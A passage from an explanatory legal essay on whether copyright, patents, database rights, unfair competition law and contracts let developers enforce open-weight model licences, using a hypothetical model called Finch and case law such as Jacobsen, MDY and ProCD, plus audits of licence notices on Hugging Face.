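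Northfield may still protect its training data, training code, later versions of Finch and records of failed experiments as trade secrets. This information could be worth a great deal to a rival building a better model, which helps explain why most developers keep it private. But keeping it secret gives Northfield no control over Mara, because she can fine-tune Finch without it. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so it wouldn't stop a rival from developing the same training method on its own.

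### Patents

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to exploit an invention for a limited period. Publishing the weights doesn't end that right, and an applicant must disclose how the invention works to get a patent in any case. A patent also binds people who have no contract with the developer, and it covers using the invention as well as copying it. In principle, a developer could permit people to use a patented method on condition that they don't use it for harassment.

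Chambers' US chapter says that bare numerical values don't fall into any category that US patent law covers. A developer would have to patent a method or a system rather than the weights themselves, such as a new way for a model to process long documents with less memory. It couldn't patent the techniques that most language models share, because a patented invention must be new.

US courts have been wary of machine-learning patents. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, an appeals court held that using generic machine learning in a new field isn't eligible for a patent unless the inventor improves the machine learning itself. The US Patent and Trademark Office has become more welcoming. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), it rejected excluding AI inventions as a category. It now tells examiners to ask whether an invention improves how computers work or advances another technical field.

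The European Patent Office treats AI models as mathematical methods, which it doesn't patent in the abstract, but it will grant a patent where a model helps solve a technical problem. WIPO's example is a neural network in a heart monitor that identifies irregular heartbeats. The UK Supreme Court adopted the European approach to computer programs in the *Emotional Perception* case. A system that uses a neural network now clears what the court's summary calls a "very low hurdle" by running on some kind of hardware, but the invention must still be new and inventive. Skadden's *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (2026), a law firm's review, suggests that broader patent protection in the UK and EU may be leading some companies to rely less on copyright and secrecy.

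Patents would still leave large gaps in enforcing a model licence. Northfield would need a patent in every country where it wanted to enforce its terms, and even large companies rarely find worldwide protection worth the cost, so Dan might live in a country where Northfield had never applied for one. A patent on the long-document method also wouldn't cover a version of Finch that someone had changed to work without that method.

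### The UK rule on computer-generated works

Section 9(3) of the UK's copyright act seems to remove the need for a human author. It applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author, and it treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author.

A developer could combine this rule with the Supreme Court's patent judgment to claim copyright in model weights. UK copyright law counts computer programs as literary works. If a neural network is a program and no human wrote its weights, the company that arranged the training would be the author. Chambers describes an argument from section 9(3) as conceivable but untested. In the Stable Diffusion case, the High Court could have considered whether copyright exists in weights, but left the point undecided.

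A serious weakness in the argument is that a literary work must also be original, meaning it must be the author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a work that by definition has no human author could meet that requirement. Also, the Supreme Court was interpreting a patent treaty, so a judge in a copyright case could give "program" a different meaning.

Parliament may also abolish section 9(3) before anyone tests it. Few other countries have such a provision. Slaughter and May's *UK Government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* reports that the government still prefers to remove it. According to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, a public consultation found that the provision was uncertain and that few people relied on it. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) says ministers have deferred the final decision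 while they monitor developments. No bill was pending in September 2026, so it remains law.

### Rights that reward investment

Developers can more easily show that they spent a lot of money than that they were creative. Spending doesn't matter for copyright, but it does for two other kinds of protection.

The EU's database right, which dates from 1996, protects a database whose maker has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Others may not extract or reuse a substantial part without permission. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that weights could qualify, and that the right would "give some teeth" to the conditions in open licences. The right would last 15 years, and a substantial new investment, such as retraining, could start a new term. It would also cover fine-tuned versions that kept a substantial part of the original weights, so Northfield could use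 it against Mara if Northfield was based in the EU.

A database has to be a collection of independent items that people can access individually. The post points out that software can look up any weight in a file, and that the Court of Justice has accepted a topographical map as a database because its contents had value to someone. But the court also requires the items to keep their value when separated. A walker can still learn something from a single location taken from a map, but nobody can learn anything from a single weight taken from Finch, even though the complete file is valuable.

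The investment test is harder to meet. The Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating new material. Training seems to create the weights, so its cost may not count. The post offers two arguments that it should. The first is that weights represent information already present in the training data. The second is that the numbers existed before training, which merely collected and organised them. But the second argument would also apply to football fixture lists, because the teams and dates existed before the leagues drew up the lists, and in 2004 the court refused to count the leagues' investment in drawing them up. The first argument is better because training does structure a huge amount of existing data, but a court would have to accept that the weights are a new presentation of that data even though nobody can read most of it back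 out of them.

If courts accepted the argument, Mistral, which is based in Paris, could claim the right in its weights, while Meta and Moonshot could not. The UK kept a similar right after leaving the EU, but the United States has no database right.

The other kind of protection is unfair competition law, under which a court has ruled for a developer. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* describes the case. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, offers an effect that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters. It trained the underlying model on artists' hand-drawn characters paired with real-life images. Another company, Yiruike, later added a similar effect to its app, B612. The court found that the two models' structure and the data in some of their layers were largely identical, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

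On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld an earlier judgment for Douyin, holding that the model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests" (China Law & Practice, *In the News*, 2025). Douyin had invested heavily in the model and earned income and a market advantage from it. The court found that Yiruike had violated the recognised business ethics of the AI industry by using the model without permission. It did not protect the model under copyright law, although Douyin had a better claim to human creativity than most language model developers would have, because of the artists' drawings.

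The judgment gives Chinese developers a way to protect their weights, but it doesn't directly settle whether they can enforce conditions on weights they have published. Yiruike had no permission, whereas everyone who downloads Kimi K3 has Moonshot's permission to do a great deal with it. Moonshot would have to persuade a court that breaking the remaining conditions was also unethical competition. It would have a reasonable case against a large Chinese cloud company that sold access to K3 without the required agreement, since both companies sell the same service and Moonshot paid to develop the model. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk notes in *Evolving China's judicial practice anti unfair competition eight typical cases* (2025) that Yiruike's effect had become a substitute for Douyin's.

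The ruling would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on harassment, because Dan doesn't compete with Northfield and his messages don't take any of its customers. Unfair competition law is therefore far better suited to enforcing the revenue clauses in the new Chinese licences than lists of harmful uses. The law also varies by country. US states have their own laws against unfair competition and misappropriation, but federal copyright law can override them.

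Northfield's strongest rights cover things that Mara, Quill and Dan do not need. Its claims to the weights themselves are untested or limited to certain countries, so it would have to rely on contract for most use restrictions.

| Right | What it covers | Does it survive public release? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in weights | The file of numbers, if a court found a human author | Yes, if it exists | Unlikely in the US; doubtful in the EU and UK |
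| Copyright in code and documentation | Inference code, training code, written descriptions | Yes | Most countries |
| Trade mark | The model's name and branding | Yes | Countries where the developer has rights in the name |
| Trade secret | Unpublished weights, training data and know-how | Not for the published weights; know-how can stay secret | US, EU, UK and elsewhere |
| Patent | A new technical method or system, but not the numbers | Yes | Only countries that have granted the patent |
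| Database right | Weights, if they count as a database; untested | Yes, if it exists | EU, for makers based there; the UK has a similar right |
| Computer-generated works rule | Possibly weights with no human author; untested | Yes, while the rule lasts | UK |
| Unfair competition | A model's structure and parameters, against a competitor that takes them | Unclear; the Beijing case involved use without permission | China |

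## Licence conditions, contracts and who is bound by them

If copyright protects a model's weights, the developer can sue for infringement, and perhaps also for breach of contract, when someone breaks the licence. If it doesn't, the developer usually has only the contract claim. Copyright claims work poorly for enforcing bans on harmful uses. Contract claims work better for this, but only against people who agreed to the contract, whereas a copyright claim can also succeed against people who didn't.

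### Conditions and covenants

A condition limits the permission itself. If a licence allows people to copy Finch "provided that" they keep Northfield's copyright notice, someone who deletes the notice has no permission, and her copies infringe copyright. A covenant is a promise made alongside the permission. If the licence lets people copy Finch and separately requires them to promise Northfield a yearly report, someone who sends no report has broken a contract but may still copy the model.

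This distinction decided *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case on open-source licences. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote software for model railways and gave it away under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. Jacobsen asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continued. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, the trial court refused because it considered the licence "intentionally broad" and saw no infringement. The law firm Proskauer's note on the appeal, *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008), identifies the central issue as whether the licence's requirements were conditions or merely covenants.

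The appeals court decided that the licence terms were conditions. Stanford CIS (2008), a research centre on internet law, points to the phrase "provided that", which introduced each requirement. The court also recognised that someone who charges nothing can still have something to lose. An open-source author may gain visitors to a website, or collaborators who find the project through its credits. Creative Commons notes that the court found that ignoring the attribution terms had harmed Jacobsen economically and damaged his reputation.

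Jacobsen wanted a copyright claim because of the remedies available. According to Google's open-source guidance, a US court can respond to infringement by ordering compensation for the owner's losses, payment of the infringer's profits, an injunction, seizure of the infringing copies, and payment of legal costs. Contract damages normally cover only a loss that the claimant can prove, which is hard for software that costs nothing. But a copyright claim does not guarantee any particular remedy. When Jacobsen's case returned to the trial court, the judge again refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not shown enough evidence of harm, and the parties settled in 2010.

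### The link to copyright that *MDY* requires

BigCode followed the approach in *Jacobsen* when it made compliance with StarCoder's bans "a condition to the grants". But under *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), calling a term a condition isn't enough. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs. Running the game copies it into the computer's memory, and Blizzard argued that players who used Glider had no permission to make that copy.

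The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this argument and treated the ban as a covenant. It also held that breaking a condition is infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute the work. Glider neither copied nor altered the game. The judges reasoned that without this requirement, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by making the licence conditional on avoiding that behaviour.

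Suppose Northfield holds copyright in Finch and its licence calls the ban on harassment a condition. A man runs Finch on his own computer and uses it to write threats. His computer copies the weights into memory, but it would do that for any prompt. The threats contain none of the weights, and sending them doesn't involve any of Northfield's rights under copyright. A court that followed *MDY* would probably still treat the ban as a covenant.

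Northfield could reply that copyright owners often limit the purpose of a licence. A film distributor, for example, may let a school show a film in class but not to a paying public. However, showing a film to the public is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, whereas harassing someone isn't.

An attribution duty is more likely to pass this test if it applies to copies of the model. Suppose the licence allows people to distribute modified versions of Finch provided that they keep Northfield's name and notices. When Mara uploads Finch-Raw without them, she is adapting and distributing the work, so her breach involves two of the owner's exclusive rights, much like Katzer's. Moonshot's requirement to display "Kimi K3" is less likely to pass, because it can apply to a company that runs the model on its own servers and gives nobody a copy. The company does copy the weights onto its servers,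 but its breach is leaving a label out of its app.

The *MDY* court suggested that unpaid fees may be a special case. A user who keeps using a work without making the required payments may infringe copyright, even though receiving payment isn't one of the exclusive rights. If copyright protected model weights, this would help developers collect licence fees more than it would help them stop harassment.

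Blizzard still won part of its case, because Glider evaded software that Blizzard used to detect such programs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, forbids trafficking in tools that get around technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley point out that published weights have no such controls, since anyone can download them. They add that the US Copyright Office doesn't regard fine-tuning a model to avoid its safeguards as circumvention. Northfield therefore couldn't use this law against Mara for training Finch to stop refusing requests.

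### What counts as agreeing

Without copyright, Northfield has to show that a user agreed to its terms, and US courts look at how the user came across them. A "clickwrap" agreement requires the user to click to accept the terms before going further, and courts enforce these agreements. With "browsewrap", a company posts terms somewhere on its site and claims that anyone who uses the site accepts them. The Ninth Circuit doesn't enforce browsewrap agreements. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), it placed a third type, "sign-in wrap", between the two. In a sign-in wrap agreement, a notice beside a sign-in button tells users that they accept the terms by continuing.

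Henderson and Lemley consider these requirements minimal and think any AI company could meet them. Meta and Stability AI already ask people to click to agree to the terms before downloading Llama and Stable Diffusion from the official repositories. But many people get open-weight models elsewhere. Other users re-upload copies with the terms changed or missing, and some services let people use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms.

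In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued Bright Data for collecting public posts from Facebook and Instagram, which Meta said broke their terms of use. The court sided with Bright Data because it could get the posts without logging in, so the terms for account holders didn't apply. Someone who downloads an unofficial copy of Finch without clicking to accept the licence could make a similar argument.

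Large companies may find it harder to deny that they agreed to a licence. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company repeatedly took data from a website whose terms appeared only after each request. The court held that the company had accepted the terms because it knew them and kept taking the data. A cloud company whose lawyers have read the Kimi K3 licence and advised on its revenue threshold might be in the same position, even if nobody there clicked "I agree", whereas a hobbyist who never opened the licence file would not be.

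A contract also doesn't normally bind later recipients of the weights. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have occasionally enforced terms that come with software and appear on screen for each new user, but a file of weights displays nothing when someone loads it.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

A user who clicked "I agree" may still have a defence called preemption. *Wrong About GPLs* (2023), a post on Kyle Mitchell's blog, explains that copyright is federal law, contract is state law, and federal law "trumps" state law on matters it covers exclusively. Copyright law deliberately leaves some material free for everyone to copy, and a company could undo that by making every user of the material promise not to copy it.

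The US Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley explain that this can apply even to material copyright doesn't protect, so Northfield can't avoid the override by conceding that it has no copyright in Finch. One appeals court disagreed about ideas, reasoning in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004) that they fall outside the Act altogether. A developer might argue the same about weights, but Henderson and Lemley think the decision contradicts the statute and hope other courts will ignore it.

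Courts disagree about whether a contract claim is equivalent to a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD had sold a database of telephone listings on disc under terms that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. Copyright probably didn't protect the listings, but the appeals court enforced the terms. It reasoned that a contract restricts only its parties, while copyright restricts everyone. Many US courts have followed this decision, which leaves the express rule with little effect on contracts.

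The appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans write out song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions, but because it didn't own the lyrics, it sued for breach of its terms of use. The court held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to control copying. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, leaving the disagreement unresolved. Henderson and Lemley count the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio and two other states, and perhaps the Ninth Circuit as agreeing with the *ML Genius* court.

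Copyright law can also override a state law that obstructs its purposes, even without an express rule. Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, relied on this in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), another dispute over copying public posts. He held that X was using mass terms to create a "private copyright system" over material it didn't own. He contrasted those terms with a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. On that reasoning, a hosting agreement that Moonshot negotiates with a cloud company would be much safer from being overridden than the public licence that led the company to negotiate.

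Henderson and Lemley expect these rules to affect three kinds of licence term differently. They think bans on using a model's outputs to train rival models are the most likely to fail. Developers have little claim to those outputs, so a developer that forbids training on them is in a similar position to Genius.

Non-commercial terms have a better chance of surviving preemption. Courts that follow *ProCD* would almost certainly uphold them against express preemption, and most courts already enforce promises to pay. But Judge Alsup counted X's wish for payment against the company. Henderson and Lemley note that a company wanting payment could ask for it, whereas a ban on commercial use keeps competitors out at any price. Moonshot's hosting clause falls between the two, because it invites companies to negotiate but names no price and leaves Moonshot free to refuse.

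Henderson and Lemley are most optimistic about responsible-use terms. A ban on impersonation, for instance, protects privacy and people's control over their own names and faces, which are separate from copyright. In another of their examples, a group uses ChatGPT to write replies for a social media disinformation campaign. If OpenAI sued, it could say that it objected to the campaign and the harm to its own business, not to the copying of text. Midjourney, an image-generation company, used to have a term that threatened to collect money from users whose infringement of someone else's intellectual property cost the company money. Courts would probably be less receptive to a term like that. Even the better terms might be unenforceable if other judges adopt Judge Alsup's approach. Henderson and Lemley think bans on socially harmful uses should survive it, as he said privacy laws should, unless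 the developer is using them to disguise a commercial restriction.

The terms that do badly under *MDY* therefore tend to do better against preemption. A ban on harassment has too little to do with copying to support an infringement claim, but for the same reason it is more likely to survive as a contract term. A duty to keep notices on copies can more easily support an infringement claim, but is more likely to be preempted as a contract term. Henderson and Lemley think that terms on naming and on how people copy or modify a model are exposed to preemption because they regulate what copyright regulates. A developer without copyright may thus find it hardest to enforce the terms meant to keep its licence attached to the model.

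European law can be more favourable to these contracts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site took flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that forbade this. The Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the EU's database right protected the data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database rules therefore didn't limit what Ryanair could impose by contract, though national law still might. Those rules give lawful users of a protected database some freedoms that a contract can't remove, so the owner of an unprotected database can be freer to restrict its customers. If a European court found that weights had no protection, Northfield could still hold Mara to terms she had accepted, but its contractual claim against Quill or Dan would be no stronger than in the United States.

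### Copyright misuse and competition law

Under the US doctrine of copyright misuse, a developer that does have copyright can lose the ability to enforce it by imposing overly restrictive licence terms. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company's standard licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. The court refused to enforce the company's copyright, even though the defendants had copied its program and had never agreed to the clause.

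If a licence banned both harassment and training rival models, an infringer who broke the harassment ban might use the other ban to defeat the whole copyright claim, even if he had no interest in training a model. Meta reduced this risk in the Llama 3.1 licence by dropping its ban on training rival models.

Misuse is a defence to copyright claims, so it may be irrelevant if weights have no copyright. Henderson and Lemley think competition law could serve some of the same purpose. Companies are generally free to refuse to deal with others, but US courts are more suspicious when a company agrees to deal only with those who promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), for example, a judge refused to dismiss a claim that LinkedIn had given better access to its data to companies that agreed not to compete with it.

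### From Northfield to Dan

The Finch example shows how far each kind of claim extends. Suppose Northfield makes people click "I agree" before they download the weights. Its licence forbids harassment and allows people to distribute modified versions only if they keep its notices and pass on the ban. Mara agrees but uploads Finch-Raw without a licence, and Quill downloads it without agreeing to anything.

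If copyright protects Finch, Mara has infringed it by distributing a modified version outside the terms of her permission. She has also broken a contract. A court could order her to stop. She earned nothing from Finch-Raw, so Northfield couldn't claim any profits. But if Northfield registered its copyright in time, a US court could award it between $750 and $30,000 for the infringed work without proof of loss, and more if the infringement was wilful.

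Quill has also copied the weights, and Mara couldn't give it more permission than she had. Its ignorance of the licence is no defence, though it may reduce the damages. Quill could argue that Northfield's licence offers permission directly to everyone who receives the model, as copyleft licences do, but it would then have to accept the conditions too. If its only breach was leaving the harassment ban out of its customers' terms, an infringement claim might fail under *MDY*, since Quill isn't distributing the weights. If Quill had no permission at all, Northfield could ask for an injunction and a share of Quill's profits.

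Dan has never had a copy of Finch's weights. He has two hundred messages that Finch generated, but they don't resemble the weights closely enough to infringe any copyright in them. Northfield has no contract with him either. His former wife can rely on harassment law, which doesn't depend on Northfield's licence.

If copyright does not protect Finch, Northfield's position is much worse. It can still sue Mara for breach of contract, but she can argue that copyright law overrides her promise to include the notices and the ban with any copies she shares. If that argument fails, Northfield has to prove a loss, which is difficult for a model it gives away. A court might order her to restore the missing terms, but the order would not bind people who already had Finch-Raw. Northfield has no contract with Quill. It might have a claim if Quill had knowingly persuaded Mara to break her contract, but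 Quill only downloaded a public file.

| Person | If copyright protects Finch | If it does not | Most useful likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara, who clicked and shared a modified copy | Infringement and breach of contract | Breach of contract, if preemption doesn't defeat it | Order to stop distributing, with copyright; otherwise small damages or an order to restore the terms |
| Quill, which downloaded her copy | Infringement if it has no permission; uncertain if it only left out the ban | Normally none | Injunction and profits, only with copyright |
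| Dan, who used the output | None | None | None for Northfield |

Copyright makes the most difference for Quill, which is also the party most worth suing because it has an address, revenue and some control over its customers.

### Whether outsiders can enforce a licence

California law has an exception that may allow someone who isn't a party to a contract to enforce it, if the parties meant it to benefit that person. *SFC v. Vizio* tests whether this exception applies to the GPL. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a non-profit that promotes free software, bought a Vizio television that contained GPL software. In 2021 it sued as a customer, not as an author of the software, and asked the court to make Vizio hand over the source code.

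Vizio first argued that only copyright law applied. LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022) reports that a federal judge disagreed and returned the case to the state court. According to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024), the state court also held in December 2023 that the Copyright Act didn't override SFC's claim. These rulings give developers a basis for arguing that copyright law doesn't preempt their contract claims. Copyright doesn't entitle anyone to receive source code, so a promise to supply it goes beyond copyright. A developer could say the same of a promise to display a notice or pass on a ban, although those promises are more closely tied to copying.

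The courts have not settled whether the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) may enforce the GPL as a third party. Judge Sandy Leal leaned towards SFC on the source code in a tentative ruling, which SFC announced in *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). Later that month, she decided a separate point for Vizio in the Superior Court of California's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), holding that version 2 of the GPL doesn't require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified software on its devices.

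In February 2026 the judge left the main dispute to a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that she found the law on buyers' rights unsettled, partly because the two sides disagreed over what the licence was intended to do. SFC also makes a simpler argument that a menu on the television offered the source code and an SFC employee accepted the offer. If the jury accepted only that argument, SFC would win as a party to its own contract, and the verdict would do little to settle whether outsiders can enforce a licence. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave the trial date as 10 August 2026. No verdict seems to have been publicly reported by early December. Even a clear victory for SFC would not bind other courts unless an appeals court upheld it in a published opinion.

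A ruling for SFC on outsiders' rights could still influence disputes over model licences. If Quill's terms forbade harassment, Dan's former wife might argue that the ban was meant to protect people like her, and that she could therefore enforce Dan's promise to Quill. Northfield might argue that Quill included the ban for Northfield's benefit. Both would have to show that Quill and Dan intended this, and Quill could prevent such claims by stating in its terms that no one else has rights under them, as many companies already do.

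## How restrictions pass to modified and redistributed models

Quill never dealt with Northfield, so Northfield relies on Mara to pass on its ban on harassment. Licences try to ensure this with a pass-on clause, which requires anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on whoever receives it. Without copyright in the weights, the restrictions bind each recipient only by contract, so if one person leaves them out, they no longer bind anyone who receives the model through her.

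### What someone who shares a copy must include

Under the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, Mara would have to include the bans as an enforceable provision in the agreement that governs her version, and tell recipients that the bans apply. She would also have to give them a copy of the licence, mark the files she changed and keep the existing copyright notices. She could choose the rest of her terms herself. The licence treats a hosted service as distribution, so Quill would have to put the bans in its customers' terms even though it never gives anyone the weights.

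Meta's Llama 4 licence mainly gives Quill a reason to control Dan, whereas OpenRAIL-M tries to bind Dan himself. Anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative of it or a product containing it must supply a copy of Meta's agreement with the model and display "Built with Llama". The agreement refers to the use policy, so a person who receives the weights also receives the bans. Quill would not have to write those bans into its own contract with Dan, but it would be responsible for not letting him break them, because the policy forbids users to "allow others" to do so.

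Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models, as quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, require distributors to give a copy of the agreement to "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives". BigCode's licence for StarCoder also requires anyone who shares a modified version to provide a model card at least as good as the original, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card*. This matters for restrictions based on a model's weaknesses, because users who don't know where a model fails can't avoid using it there. Derived models' cards usually fall short of this standard. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

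### What counts as a derivative model

A pass-on clause needs to define the models it covers. OpenRAIL-M's definition includes modifications of the model, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, internal activations or outputs to make the new model perform similarly. It expressly includes distillation and training on synthetic data. Meta's licence refers to "derivative works" but doesn't define them. A court would probably start from the meaning in copyright law, which gives little guidance if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

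| What someone makes from the model | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | Covered | Very probably covered |
| Compressed version | Covered | Very probably covered |
| Merged model | Covered, with no minimum share | Probably covered |
| Model distilled from its outputs | Covered if meant to perform similarly | Must carry the Llama name; otherwise unclear |
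| Plain outputs, such as an essay | Not a derivative, but the user may not use them in breach of the bans | Not a derivative in any obvious sense; the use policy still binds the user |

Some cases are harder than the table suggests. For example, Mara could publish an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only when loaded with Finch. The adapter contains none of Finch's weights, but it seems to be "based on" Finch, so OpenRAIL-M probably covers it. The definition may matter less than usual here, because anyone who wants to use the adapter also needs Finch and may have to accept Northfield's terms to get it.

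Some restrictions may serve no purpose when they pass to a distilled model. Suppose a researcher uses Finch to sort 10,000 film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, then trains a tiny model on the results. The tiny model imitates Finch at this one task and can do nothing else. It's unclear whether it "performs similarly", and a ban on harassment would be pointless for a model that can't write.

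Chae and colleagues point out that models can have a much broader range of derivatives than software can. Their list includes in-context learning, in which a user steers a model by putting examples in the prompt, and systems in which several models work together as agents. A prompt changes none of Finch's weights and creates no new model, so it would be odd to call the result a derivative. But a company that runs Finch with such a prompt is still using Finch, so the bans apply whether or not the result is a derivative.

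A broad definition also can't create rights the developer lacks. Even if Northfield held a copyright in Finch's weights, it would have little claim to a student model that contains none of them, so it would need a contract with whoever trained the student.

### When the terms of two models collide

When a model combines work under different licences, the restrictions of all of them usually apply. Someone who merges an Apache 2.0 model with an OpenRAIL-M model can publish the result with OpenRAIL-M's bans on certain uses and the notices that Apache 2.0 requires. If one parent is for non-commercial use only, so is the merged model.

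Copyleft can make it impossible to release a merged model without breaching a licence. Suppose a hobbyist averages the weights of a model under version 3 of the GPL with those of a model under OpenRAIL-M. The GPL requires her to release the merged model under the GPL without further restrictions, but OpenRAIL-M requires her to attach its list of forbidden uses, so no licence satisfies both. She can still run the model privately, because both duties arise only when she shares it. She could also ask one of the developers for an exception, or publish only the names of the two models and the proportions so that other people can merge them.

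The conflict is less serious if copyright doesn't cover the weights. The hobbyist then doesn't need the GPL's permission and can probably disregard its terms, though OpenRAIL-M may still bind her as a contract if she clicked to accept it. The GPL is also a poor fit for models. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that software licences don't define machine-learning concepts, and argues that someone could make a GPL-licensed model closed-source without violating any term.

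Real projects often combine several types of licence. Duan and colleagues give the example of MixLoRA, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2, which has Meta's own licence, on a dataset whose Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use. A company that read only the Apache licence would miss the uses Meta bans and the dataset's non-commercial term, though a court might not extend that term to the model.

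### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, together with several smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning other companies' models, Qwen and Llama, on answers that R1 had written. Chae and colleagues report that these distilled models come under both the MIT licence and the terms of their base models.

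This makes little practical difference for the versions built on Qwen, because their base models had an Apache 2.0 licence, but it matters a great deal for the versions built on Llama. DeepSeek could apply the MIT licence to its own contributions, but it couldn't waive Meta's terms. A defence contractor that checked only the MIT licence would not know about Meta's ban on military use.

DeepSeek's model cards mention the base models' licences, but the label at the top of the download page, which most software reads, is just "MIT". Meta's licence requires the names of models built from Llama to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek used names like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Unless Meta agreed to an exception, DeepSeek seems to have told users about Meta's terms without following all of them itself.

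### Missing texts and lost notices

Mara could fail to pass on Northfield's terms by naming the right licence but leaving out its text and Northfield's copyright notice, or by wrongly labelling Finch-Raw "Apache 2.0". Either might be a breach, but only if Northfield's terms bound her and she had no separate permission. Researchers can check files and labels for thousands of models at once, but they can't check who agreed to which terms.

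The MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD licences require people who redistribute a work to keep the licence text and copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where these were missing. They traced 124,278 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub, and selected the 28,724 in which each part had a label for one of these licences.

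Only 4.2% of the 4,077 models in those chains included the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the 16,408 applications, 74.2% had both. Well-known developers did no better than the rest, with both present in only seven of 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organisations. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the sites explains much of the gap. GitHub users expect a licence file at the top of every project, whereas Hugging Face has people enter the licence as a label in the model card.

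Jewitt and colleagues argue that a label without the licence text leaves users legally exposed, because the permission and its conditions are in the text. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary users. A developer who chose "Apache 2.0" from a menu would struggle to sue someone who relied on that label, and anyone can look up the Apache licence. The missing files matter more for passing terms on, since nobody can preserve a notice that the original developer never supplied. The sentence-comparison model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache label but no licence text, and 907 of the applications use it.

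The audit also checked whether the few existing notices were passed on. Of 58 links from a properly documented dataset to a model, 16 kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. The applications without the notice did not necessarily breach the license, because the duty to keep notices applies to distribution. Many applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs, so their authors may never have distributed a copy of the model.

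The audit excluded RAIL, Llama and Gemma licences, so it doesn't measure how often use restrictions get lost. A missing licence text would do more damage with these licences than with MIT, whose basic terms are widely known. Someone who receives an OpenRAIL model without the text doesn't get the list of banned uses.

### Labels that change from parent to child

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the licence labels of parent and child models across 320,065 links on Hugging Face. The label changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000 cases. The paper put the twenty most common licences in an order in which 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Gemma, Llama and RAIL licences were mostly near the start, and permissive or copyleft licences were mostly near the end. When a Gemma label changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT.

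Many of these labels are probably wrong, because a person who fine-tunes Gemma under Google's earlier terms can't remove those terms from the result. But a changed label doesn't prove a breach. OpenRAIL licences let people choose their own terms as long as they keep the bans, and an uploader might select "Apache 2.0" while describing the parent's restrictions in the model card, much as DeepSeek did. A model that keeps its parent's label may still break the licence if the files are missing.

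The researchers suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Confusion is another plausible cause. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) read samples of online discussions about licences. Questions about what the terms allowed made up 21.1% of the discussions on pages for language models, compared with 3.6% for ordinary software projects. Half of the discussions about models were still open when sampled. Developers who get no answer about whether they may sell a fine-tuned model may well guess.

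Another problem is that many models have no licence label. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, collected 317,133 language models from Hugging Face, of which 188,976 had no stated licence. They trained a program called SemFin to predict the missing labels from other tags on the model's page and from the names of the settings in the configuration file that software needs to load the model. SemFin predicted the licence correctly for about 74% of models that were not used to train it.

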